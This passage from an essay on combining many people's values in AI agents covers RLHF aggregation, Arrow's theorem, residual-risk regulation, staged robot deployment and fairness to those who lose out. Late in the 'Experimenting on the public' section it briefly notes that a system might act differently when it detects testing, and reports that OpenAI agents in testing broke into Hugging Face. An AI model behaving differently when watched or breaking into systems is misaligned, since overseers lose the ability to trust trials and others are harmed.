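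*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of users. The method assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts her choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains one chatbot, improving it at each step for the group it currently serves worst.

The MaxMin-RLHF paper shows how pooling can fail a minority, using GPT-4 to simulate the users. When two groups were equal in size, a single pooled reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67 per cent accuracy and the second's with 70 per cent. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than chance. A chatbot trained on that unequal mix beat the original model 55 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. Training with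 MaxMin-RLHF raised these win rates to 57.5 and 60 per cent.

Since both groups did better, this experiment doesn't show how much a majority loses under maximin when only one group can get what it wants. A smaller experiment doesn't show this either, because one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a short, positive review satisfies both. Maximin also depends on knowing which group is worst served, but comparisons between answers only show how far apart two answers are for one group, not how well off that group is compared with another. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model would make that group look better served without changing the model's predictions. A developer therefore has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before using the method.

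### How much comparisons can reveal

People do not always choose the answer they value more. They often waver between two answers they value almost equally, but seldom choose wrongly when a lot is at stake. Their choices therefore carry some information about intensity. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by giving each user a value between 0 and 1 for every answer. A user who values answer x at u(x) and answer y at u(y) chooses x with probability

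1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where a higher β means that people choose more reliably.

The lorry example fits this model if a loss of 5 counts as a difference of 1 and a gain of 1 counts as a difference of 0.2. When β is 5, each of the 60 favours the move 73 per cent of the time, and each of the 40 rejects it more than 99 per cent of the time. The move wins 44 per cent of all comparisons, so an agent that pools them rejects it. When β is 10, the 60 favour the move 88 per cent of the time, it wins 53 per cent of comparisons, and the agent adopts it. More reliable choices lead to the worse decision here because the comparisons distinguish less between slight and strong preferences.

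Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion. This is the highest average value that any policy could have achieved, divided by the average that the method actually delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. For the lorries, the present route has an average value of 0.40 and the new one 0.12, so wrongly moving them gives a ratio of 3.3. When each user supplies only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

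(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 5 when β is 10.

The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses a small minority with intense preferences. With β at 10, suppose that 4.8 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every answer then wins half its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish the special one, even though its average value is 0.048, five times that of any other. If each user made several comparisons, a more elaborate method might detect the minority from patterns in their choices, but they show that RLHF and many standard voting rules would not.

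Nash learning from human feedback chooses a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, and its distortion matches the limit exactly. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad. When developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they normally do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β if the answers people compared differ greatly from those the original model tends to give. These worst cases don't measure how much value a typical chatbot loses. Gölz and colleagues treat a high average as only a minimal requirement, since it can still leave a minority badly served.

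Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by giving different users different mixes of answers. They measure each group's distortion against the best single mix for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, and the model is allowed to give that answer every time, the group's distortion can approach 1, which means almost no loss.

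The method was tested on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home. It used only one simulated choice per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Nash learning, which learned one mix for everyone, raised the overall average but left the worst-served group worse off than random serving did.

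The method requires someone to name the groups in advance and to know which of them each user belongs to. For a given level of error, it also needs about ten times as many comparisons in total for a group that makes up 1 per cent of users as for one that makes up 10 per cent. Tailoring decisions to each person is possible for individual choices, such as which coffee to drink, but not for shared ones, such as which street the lorries take.

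### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that some limits on combining preferences don't come from poor data. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of options into one ranking for the group. In its usual modern form, it holds that with at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule can meet all these conditions:

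- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, consistent group ranking. Consistent means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- The group ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
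- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever anyone else prefers.

Majority voting on pairs of options can violate the consistency condition. If one person ranks A above B above C, a second ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

The Borda count violates the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose 60 people rank A above B above C, and 40 rank B above C above A. If A and B are the only options, A wins by 60 to 40. If C is also an option, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, which averages 70 per cent. A reward model that pools these comparisons will then score B above A, though nobody has changed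 their mind about A and B.

A developer could therefore change a chatbot's behaviour by including a bad answer in the comparisons. The people comparing answers can manipulate the result too. If the 60 falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that pooled learning inherits this incentive to misreport.

The theorem implies that a system which ranks three or more options for many people, using only their rankings, must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. It doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad or that no agent can be acceptable. It doesn't apply when there are only two options, such as moving the lorries or leaving them where they are. It also doesn't rule out maximising the sum or maximin, because both use information about how well off people are, which rankings leave out. If that information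 is unreliable, though, using it to avoid Arrow's theorem may not lead to better decisions.

Restricting the kinds of disagreement can also help. Suppose an odd number of residents must choose a delivery time, and each likes a time less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Majority voting then produces no cycles, and the middle resident's favourite wins a majority against any other time. A designer can also drop the condition that rules out a dictator. An assistant that follows only Alice's ranking meets all the other conditions, but Alice's preferences then decide what happens to Carol.

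### A small weight and no weight

Many agents maximise a weighted sum of several values, and one might expect a value with a small weight to get a small share of the benefits. That depends on how each value grows. Suppose an agent divides one resource between two groups. The first group has weight w and gets share x, and the other has the remaining weight and gets the rest. If the value of a share is its logarithm, the agent maximises

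w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x)

At the best division, shifting a little of the resource from one group to the other doesn't change the combined value, so w ÷ x = (1 − w) ÷ (1 − x), which gives x = w. A group with weight 0.1 gets a tenth of the resource.

If the value of a share is its size, the agent maximises wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) instead. Each bit of the resource adds more to the total if it goes to the group with the larger weight, so that group gets everything, and a group with weight 0.49 gets nothing. If the value of a share is its square root, the split falls between the other two.

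| Weight of the first group | Share with logarithms | Share with square roots | Share with linear values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 49% | 48% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer's assurance that its agent gives third parties "some weight" means little unless we also know how the agent values each additional unit a group receives. If value is logarithmic, the first units matter so much that any group with positive weight gets a share. But a group can have nearly half the weight and still do as badly as if it had none when value is linear.

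*Consequences of Misaligned AI* examines what happens to values that have no weight in an agent's objective. In its model, one person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on it could have gone to attributes the objective includes.

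In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can total at most 100, so the best result is 5 on each, a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends with 7.1 on each of those and 0 on the other two, a total of 14.1.

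That loss is substantial but limited. The theorem that harm can become arbitrarily large further assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If community well-being can't go below 0, the loss has a limit. The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed and that the agent is free to change the attributes the objective omits. If the agent held those attributes at their current levels, and its objective valued the others as the person does, any improvement in the objective would be a real gain for her.

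There is an argument that many different weightings would be adequate, even though this result can make it seem that a designer must get every weight right. Suppose an AI gives some weight to satisfying people's preferences and the rest to their happiness. With anything from 5 to 95 per cent on preferences, the outcomes may vary enormously, but most people could accept any of them. The danger is near the extremes. Close to 0 per cent, people are happy but their wishes count for nothing, while close to 100 per cent they may get everything they ask for and be miserable.

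Whether 5 per cent of the weight is too close to 0 depends on diminishing returns, as the table shows. With logarithms, it secures 5 per cent of the resource, whereas with linear values it secures nothing. A limit can have a similar effect to diminishing returns if each extra unit of a score uses up more of it than the one before, as in the content example, where the values are linear. If the objective in that example included diversity and community well-being at a tenth of the weight of the other two values, each would rise from 0 to 0.7, and the total of the four scores would rise from 14.1 to 15.5. Whether 0.7 is adequate depends on how bad life is at that level. The argument also depends on the objective including every value that matters, so a value that the designer forgot gets no protection.

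The two claims are therefore compatible. An omitted value can fall to its minimum, while many different positive weights may be adequate if returns diminish or the resources needed for further gains rise quickly enough. But both claims concern a set of values as a whole, and a result that is adequate overall may not be adequate for each person affected. If the clinic divided its 20 appointments by the logarithmic rule and gave the 30 patients who book by hand a weight of 0.1, they would share two appointments, so each would have a 1 in 15 chance of getting one. Those patients would get nothing from the other 18 appointments, whereas someone who gives her own comfort a weight of 0.1 still benefits from the values that make up the other 0.9.

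## Limiting the harm and keeping the decision open to revision

A rule for combining values sets an agent's goal, but it doesn't settle how much harm the agent may do when it fails to reach that goal, or when it works as intended and some stakeholders still lose out. Van Lier and colleagues address this by requiring that residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after safety measures, be limited, justified and modifiable.

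A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the harm the system can do. Whether the risk is justified depends partly on who bears it and whether they can get protection or redress. The risk is modifiable if people can revise their assessment of it later. Van Lier and colleagues illustrate this last condition with playgrounds, where children have burned themselves on equipment as temperatures have risen. An inspector who approved a metal slide 30 years ago may have been right at the time, but the slide now needs another inspection.

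### When a risk is limited

Suppose a hospital wants a robot that delivers meals and medicines and learns from the staff how to do it better. It will make 400 deliveries a day. About four times a day it will drop a tray, and a patient will wait for another meal. Once in 400,000 deliveries, or about every three years, it will give a patient someone else's medicine. The rarer failure is more worrying, as with the booking assistant that seldom errs but cancels operations. Van Lier and colleagues accept that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair.

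They add several factors to likelihood and severity. One is the number of people exposed. If 1,000 hospitals bought the robot, one patient a day would get the wrong medicine, even though no single robot had become less reliable. Another is how vulnerable those people are, since a collision that bruises a nurse may break an 85-year-old's hip. Duration and reversibility also matter. A blocked corridor clears in a minute, but once the robot has shown a medical record to a visitor, nobody can undo the disclosure.

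The system's resources also limit what it can do. A robot that can only carry trays will waste an hour if it misjudges what a ward needs, but one that can also order supplies could waste a month's budget. The hospital could therefore cap the robot's spending at £50 a day. Finally, small risks can accumulate. If each delivery holds up a nurse for 30 seconds, nobody will report an incident, but 400 deliveries a day take three hours and 20 minutes of nursing time.

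An average risk can hide a much higher risk to some people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive decides what to regulate, puts the average yearly risk of death from domestic and other gas use in the late 1990s at 1 in 1,510,000 across the whole population. The danger was greater for tenants, often young, whose landlords avoided paying for safety checks. If the whole risk had fallen on one person in 100, each of them would have faced a yearly risk of about 1 in 15,000.

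Van Lier and colleagues don't explain how to turn these factors into a decision. A total score would be risky because exposing few people could make up for a permanent injury. It seems better to let a severe and irreversible harm disqualify a design, however well it does on everything else.

### Outcomes to rule out

Multiplying likelihood by severity can make the risk of a catastrophe look minor. Suppose one system is certain to kill one person a year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. Both have an expected toll of one death a year. But after the first death investigators can find the cause and change the design, whereas after the catastrophe it is too late to correct the decision for most of the people it affected. The risk of a catastrophe therefore fails the third condition as well as the first.

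Very low estimates of risk are also hard to trust. If engineers calculate a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance they have overlooked something that makes it one in 1,000, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible oversight.

HSE similarly holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Its policy on precaution applies only when there is good reason, from evidence or a plausible account of the cause, to believe that serious harm might occur, and when there is too much uncertainty for an ordinary risk assessment. Without these conditions, the principle would forbid almost everything, since one can always imagine some chain of events that leads from a booking assistant to a disaster. When the conditions are met, HSE works from a credible bad scenario. For example, it might assume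 that a suspect chemical does cause cancer and control it accordingly.

People with conflicting values may find it easier to agree on which outcomes an agent should avoid than on what it should achieve. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss AI systems that could change the world in ways humanity could not stop. They acknowledge that people dispute what it would mean for such a system to be aligned with everyone. But nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, and there may be many other outcomes that nearly everyone considers worse than the present. They therefore suggest that "misaligned" may be a more useful concept than "aligned" for systems with many stakeholders.

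Nurses in the hospital may want the robot to serve the busiest ward first, patients may want hot lunches, and relatives may want it to wait while they talk to the doctor. They could disagree about these priorities for a long time and still quickly agree that the robot must never block a fire exit or hand out medicine without a check. These prohibitions make it safer to let the argument continue.

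The method has limits. People agree most about the worst outcomes, which are the furthest from most of an agent's daily decisions. Critch and Krueger set the threshold at human survival, which a system could meet while treating millions of people badly. People who agree that an outcome is terrible may also disagree about how much risk of it to accept. The present is also a poor baseline for someone who is already badly off. For example, a patient who gets no lunch under the current arrangements has less to fear from a clumsy robot than the hospital's managers do.

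### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for judging whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall (European Commission, *Article 9*). Looking at the hazards only separately would be misleading. If a system has 50 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent.

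Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then, where appropriate, control the risks they can't eliminate. They must also give information, and training if necessary, to the organisations that use the system. The Act sets no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, the law firm Garrigues gives the date as 2 August 2028. The warehouse software that sets the workers' pace would probably fall under the earlier date and the hospital robot under the later one. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu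 allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for products covered by EU safety law where other EU law protects people at least as well, so it is unclear how much of Article 9 will apply to robots.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk management framework for AI in 2023. As van Lier and colleagues describe it, the framework calls on organisations to document and monitor residual risks, tell people about them, and compare them with an explicit risk tolerance. It leaves that tolerance to be set by organisations, communities, regulators and industry standards. A company that chose its own tolerance could set it just above the risk of the product it already sells.

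HSE does give figures, though it calls them guidelines and confines them to the risk of death.

| One person's yearly risk of death | Workers | Members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions | Unacceptable |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Unacceptable |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
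| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable |

The public's limit is stricter because the risk falls on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE proposes a separate limit for large accidents at major industrial sites, such as a chemical works next to a housing estate. It would treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

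The upper limits are weak protection by themselves, and most of the protection comes from the requirement to reduce risks further. If each of the 60 warehouse workers faced an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000, one of them would die about every 17 years. At the 1999–2000 rate for British construction, 1 in 21,438, one would die about every 357 years. HSE says that its limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often decides the matter first.

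### What a reduction in risk may cost

British law requires employers to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that might explode. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At 2003 values, HSE counts £1,336,800 for each death, £207,200 for each permanent injury, £20,500 for each serious injury and £300 for each slight one, for a total of about £37.1 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance over its lifetime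 is 1 in 4,000. Dividing the total by 4,000 gives an expected harm of about £9,283 over the plant's lifetime.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the company refuse any measure that cost more than £9,283. The ALARP test multiplies this figure by a factor for gross disproportion, which HSE thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk. A new £60,000 valve would be within that limit, but a £500,000 redesign would not. If another measure cost £120,000 but saved £40,000 in repairs, it would count as £80,000, and the company would probably have to adopt it.

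HSE warns that estimates in such calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the explosion were three times as likely as the company thought, the ceiling would rise to nearly £280,000, and a measure costing £200,000 might be practicable. A company also cannot use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk, or to justify departing from established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. The rule about good practice helps less with new kinds of agent, because engineers may not have established any yet.

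The EU's wording appears stricter because it requires reduction as far as technically feasible and does not mention cost, so the £500,000 redesign might be compulsory. Van Lier and colleagues ask for reduction "as far as reasonably possible", which allows cost to count but does not specify how much. The British test is the easiest of the three to apply and to challenge, because anyone who disagrees can point to the number they dispute.

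### Harms without a price

The method hardly fits non-physical harms, and even for physical risks, some of the necessary numbers don't exist. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for irreversible effects on future generations.

Suppose the hospital's robot moves to a care home and learns that evenings run more smoothly if it brings everyone their nightclothes at eight. The residents go along with it. No one is injured, and there may be fewer falls, but the residents no longer decide when their day ends. This loss of autonomy has no obvious unit and involves no incidents to count. Complaints won't reveal it either, because there will be fewer of them the more smoothly the robot runs the home.

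How often an agent insults a group's values is a poor measure of how bad the insult is. Suppose a hospital's robot takes away the bodies of the dead before relatives of one faith have washed them. If this happens to three families in a year with 600 deaths, the failure rate is only 0.5 per cent, but those three may be all the families of that faith who lost someone. Putting a cash value on the insult would also imply that the hospital could keep doing it as long as it could afford to.

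For such harms, rules about how the agent treats people are more useful than numbers. The robot could ask each resident when she wants to go to bed, and staff could keep it out of a room until the family says it may enter. Some regulators already base decisions on more than figures. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run certain adventure activities, although HSE notes that the historic risk of death was low. But public concern is an unreliable guide because it follows events that make the news, and three bereaved families from a small community may get no coverage.

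### Four stages from the workshop to the home

Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing autonomous robots in four stages. They start from Kate Darling's observation in *The New Breed* (2021) that people have long lived with animals that don't share their values. We can't predict exactly what a dog will do, but we can judge roughly what it can and can't do from its body, past behaviour and surroundings, and we adjust to that. The first two stages are meant to make robots predictable in the same limited sense.

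**System alignment** is the developers' task. They test whether the robot works reliably in difficult conditions and copes with faults such as a broken sensor. They also check whether its appearance gives people the right idea of its abilities. Van Lier and colleagues object to eyes that can't see and to calling a robot a "friend". They also cite Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas, whose joints move in ways that no person's can, so people nearby may not expect its next movement. If developers can't remove such a mismatch, they must explain and demonstrate it. They must also disclose what they don't know about the robot and respond with more tests, narrower operating conditions or stronger safeguards. If they still can't credibly limit the risk, they shouldn't release the robot.

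**Context alignment** concerns where the robot will work and in what role. A group that includes specialists in the field, practitioners, regulators, social scientists and ethicists takes the developers' documents and lists what could go wrong there. For the hospital robot, the list might include a confused patient who takes it for a nurse. The group estimates how likely and how severe each problem is, and finds the residual risk acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable if someone reduces it. (Whether such a group has the authority to decide this for everyone else is a separate matter.)

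The group can ask for changes to the surroundings, such as a separate corridor for the robot. Because these changes may burden staff and disabled visitors, van Lier and colleagues allow them only if the robot is the preferred option for the job and the job is worth doing there. Otherwise the robot goes back to the developers until it meets the group's standards. A refusal isn't permanent, since both the robot and people's understanding of it may improve.

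In **normative alignment**, the robot starts work in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, where it is fairly clear who the stakeholders are and several people can supervise it. It might begin on one ward, at night, carrying only linen. At each step the organisation decides the robot's role, who sets its norms and who oversees it. If the robot learns something harmful or merely inconvenient, the overseers can remove the behaviour, change how they introduce the robot, or stop introducing it. This stage produces an "authorised envelope", the set of behaviours the robot may learn from then on.

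**Individual alignment** takes place in private homes, where the robot adapts to its user within the envelope and only for its approved purpose. Van Lier and colleagues compare the rules they want for this stage to those for pets. Anyone may keep a hamster, but some animals require a licence, and the authorities can take away a dangerous dog. A monitoring team could likewise disable a faulty robot and remove it from the home, insurance could compensate people harmed by the robot, and owners who misuse a specialised robot could lose their licence.

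Van Lier and colleagues want the envelope to include behaviours that are acceptable to everyone and exclude those that help some people while inconveniencing others. But almost everything a robot does in a busy corridor inconveniences somebody, so under a strict reading it could learn very little. Elsewhere they allow behaviour that is useful only to some people if there are credible reasons for it. This is more workable, but it brings back the disagreement that the envelope was meant to settle.

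Van Lier and colleagues want to stop relying on the machine to work out the right action, and the early stages do move much of that work to people. In the last stage, however, a robot that is still learning must stay within the envelope of limits people have set. If engineers can't fully encode a society's values, they may also have trouble encoding a limit such as "nothing that would bother the neighbours".

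### Experimenting on the public

The scheme rests on an idea that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel set out in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). Some technologies change society in ways that no laboratory can reproduce, so their effects become known only after people start using them. Releasing one is therefore an experiment on society. Van de Poel argues that we should treat it as one, proceeding in small, well-documented steps, with people's well-being at the centre and the option to adapt or stop.

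Van Lier and colleagues' staged scheme makes good sense for a robot that one hospital can try on one ward, but nobody has tested it yet. They acknowledge that they haven't settled who would oversee the stages or what laws would enforce them. They also leave open how the scheme would change for software without a physical body.

The change might have to be large. A robot on wheels can't climb stairs, so its body limits the harm it can do, whereas a software agent can gain a new ability as soon as somebody connects it to a bank account. Software also spreads much faster. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 uses. A trial of ten copies, each used 40 times a day for 90 days, has about a 30 per cent chance of revealing it. If a company then releases the software and people use it ten million times a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day.

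Limits on each person's risk don't help with this. If 100 million people used a system that exposed each of them to a 1 in a million yearly risk of death, each person's risk would count as broadly acceptable under HSE's guideline, and about 100 of them would die every year. HSE recognises that the total risk may be unacceptable even if each person's share is small, but its figures for large accidents apply to deaths in a single event.

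Trials can also mislead. Critch and Krueger note that a system able to tell when it is being tested could behave differently during the test than afterwards. A robot that did this would pass every stage without showing the overseers how it behaves at home. A trial can also do harm itself, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents still in testing broke into Hugging Face.

The most serious objection is that people affected by these experiments may not have agreed to take part. Medical research normally requires each participant's consent, but patients can't avoid a robot that works on their ward, and the warehouse's neighbours can't avoid its lorries. Requiring everyone's consent would stop almost any trial of this kind. If 1,000 people were each 99 per cent likely to agree, independently of one another, the chance that all would agree would be about 1 in 23,000. Van de Poel's conditions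 instead include informing people, getting approval from a democratically legitimate body, and letting people influence the experiment and withdraw from it. A patient could ask for a nurse to bring her meals. The neighbours could withdraw only by moving house, so their protection depends on the quality of the approval and on how quickly someone can stop the lorries.

### Monitoring, withdrawal and redress

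Monitoring partly makes up for the lack of testing because it can reveal harms that the trials missed. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how far a system's norms diverge from people's values, for individuals, for groups and over time. They argue that one breach of a norm may be noise, but a pattern of breaches or protests suggests that the norm no longer fits. They also warn that high compliance is ambiguous. Nurses who always step aside for the robot may think the arrangement sensible or may fear a reprimand. The paper is a research agenda and does not specify how large or persistent a divergence should be before the norms are changed.

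Somebody has to choose those thresholds, preferably before the release, when the company has less to lose by stopping. Suppose the hospital expects two minor collisions in every 10,000 deliveries, and decides to pause the robot if there are six or more. If collisions occur at random and at the expected rate, there is less than a 2 per cent chance of an unnecessary pause in any batch of 10,000. But if the true rate triples, the hospital will notice in only 55 per cent of batches. Lowering the trigger to four raises this to 85 per cent, but also causes an unnecessary pause in about one batch in seven when the rate hasn't changed. Either trigger might be reasonable if the collisions cause only bruises, but one dose of the wrong medicine should be enough to pause the robot. The hospital should also count collisions separately for patients who use walking frames, since an unchanged total could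 hide a shift towards the patients most likely to be badly hurt by a fall.

A trigger is useful only if the agent can still be withdrawn. If software runs on its developer's computers, the developer can often switch off every copy within minutes, which partly makes up for how quickly the software spreads. The developer can't do this if it has published the model for anyone to download. Depending on the agent also makes it harder to withdraw. If the hospital dismisses its porters after a successful first year, it will have nobody to carry the meals when the robot has to stop, and it will be tempted to ignore the alarm.

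Stopping everything at once can also be dangerous. Critch and Krueger compare it to every doctor in a hospital taking the same day off sick, though any one of them could do so safely. A partial shutdown can be dangerous too, as when a pilot takes off as usual after the air traffic controllers have gone home. So a withdrawal plan needs rehearsals and a fallback, and some agents may have to hand over their work gradually.

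Redress gives people who never agreed to a risk some protection when it harms them. It can be cheap when the harm is rare and easy to repair. If 100,000 households have a robot and one in 1,000 suffers £2,000 of damage in a year, an annual levy of £2 per household covers all the damage. The fund this creates should also cover visitors and neighbours, who don't own the robot. It should pay them without requiring proof that somebody was careless, because the company holds the records that would show it.

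However, people can't claim compensation for a loss they don't know about. A patient who fails to get an appointment at the clinic can't tell whether she was unlucky or whether someone's assistant was faster, and her loss may be too small to be worth a claim. The clinic would have to check for itself whether patients are losing out this way and change how it allocates appointments. Compensation also can't make an extreme risk acceptable, because it comes after the harm and would be no use to anyone after the kind of disaster that Critch and Krueger want to prevent.

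## Justifying the loss to those who bear it

Even after a developer has limited an agent's harm as far as is reasonable, some people will still lose out, and they may ask why the loss should fall on them. Suppose a navigation agent finds that 1,000 drivers can each save five minutes a day by cutting through Mill Street before dawn, but each of the street's 20 residents loses 60 minutes of sleep because of the noise. For simplicity, assume a minute of sleep is worth as much as a minute saved on the road.

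### The largest total

A utilitarian would add up the minutes. The drivers gain 5,000 a day and the residents lose 1,200, so the shortcut produces a net gain of 3,800. This reasoning counts everyone's minutes alike, and it is a good answer to a driver who wants to know why she should sit in traffic. It is a much worse answer to a resident, because it puts no limit on what she may have to lose. The shortcut would still produce a net gain if each resident lost 249 minutes a night. With twice as many drivers, there would be a net gain even if the residents were kept awake all night.

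A utilitarian can reply that serious sleep loss does more damage per minute than a short delay. If each lost minute of sleep counted five times as much, the residents' loss would rise to 6,000 and the shortcut would fail. But it would pass again with more than 1,200 drivers.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, traces the problem to adding up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. A large enough advantage to some people can then justify any disadvantage to someone else. His example is a polluting factory that benefits Sweden as a whole, but whose neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive a much smaller share of the money.

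Hansson's *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death and exposing each of 100 people to a 1 per cent chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1 respectively, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must expose the single person. Many people would rather spread the risk. In a harder version, either a repairman faces the 90 per cent chance or each of 10,000 neighbours faces a 1 in 1,000 chance. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker might still spare the repairman. This is harder to accept, because sparing him raises the expected deaths from 0.9 to 10, and the neighbours could demand a justification too.

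### Compensation in theory and in practice

A much stricter test is whether the change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The shortcut fails this test, and would still fail if only one resident lost a single minute.

A rule that allowed only Pareto improvements would spare the residents, but it would also give everyone a veto over everyone else. Hansson raises this difficulty for any rule that requires people's actual consent. You could stop me from driving in your town, I could stop you from heating your house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". The rule would also protect whatever arrangement already exists. If the agent has been using Mill Street for a year, closing the shortcut would add five minutes to each driver's trip, so closing it isn't a Pareto improvement either. The rule would therefore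 favor a company that launched its software before anyone could object.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a more permissive test, under which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. If everyone values a minute at 10p, the drivers gain £500 a day and the residents lose £120. Each driver could pay 12p to cover the loss and still be 38p better off, so the shortcut passes. It passes even if no driver pays anything, which makes the test strange to explain to a resident who loses an hour's sleep and receives none of the £6 that would compensate her.

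The test also favours people with money. Residents of a wealthy street might want £30 each for the same lost hour. The total of £600 a night would exceed the drivers' gain, so the agent could not send the traffic there. Mill Street gets the traffic because its residents would settle for less. A defender can say that paying compensation for every small change would cost too much, and that most people will gain from a long series of such changes. This may be true when the losers vary, but it doesn't help people who lose every morning.

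If the drivers do pay, each resident receives £6 a night. The shortcut is then a Pareto improvement, provided the money fully makes up for the lost hour. The charge also discourages trips that save little time, since a driver won't pay 12p to save one minute. But some residents may not want to sell their sleep at that price. A surgeon who operates at eight may need the hour far more than the £6. Paying her without her agreement forces her to sell at a price somebody else has set, but requiring her agreement brings back the veto. She should at least be able to dispute the amount.

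### One person's complaint against another's

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) starts from the idea that an action should be justified to each person separately. Under his view, contractualism, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To judge whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare her complaint, which is what she loses under a policy compared with the best alternative for her, with the complaints of other individuals. A resident's complaint against the shortcut is 60 minutes, and a driver's complaint against closing it is five. The shortcut therefore fails, whether there are 1,000 drivers or a million, because the drivers' complaints are not added together.

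In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. He is getting painful electric shocks, and his rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes to free him. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and viewers can't combine theirs into a larger one, because nobody suffers the combined loss.

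This explains well why the residents of Mill Street have a grievance, but it can make very large benefits count for too little. If each driver saved 59 minutes instead of five, the residents would still have the stronger complaint, so the town would give up 59,000 minutes a day to save 1,200. When complaints are equally strong, Scanlon allows the larger group to prevail, so if each driver saved 60 minutes, the drivers would win by 1,000 to 20. It is hard to believe that one more minute per driver should reverse the decision.

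The verdict also depends on what counts as one policy. Suppose there are 13 streets like Mill Street, and every driver's journey is long enough to use them all. Each shortcut fails on its own because a resident loses 60 minutes and a driver saves only five. As a single policy, the 13 shortcuts save each driver 65 minutes and no resident loses more than 60, so they pass, even though they wake 260 people instead of 20. A developer could get the shortcuts approved by putting them all in one software update.

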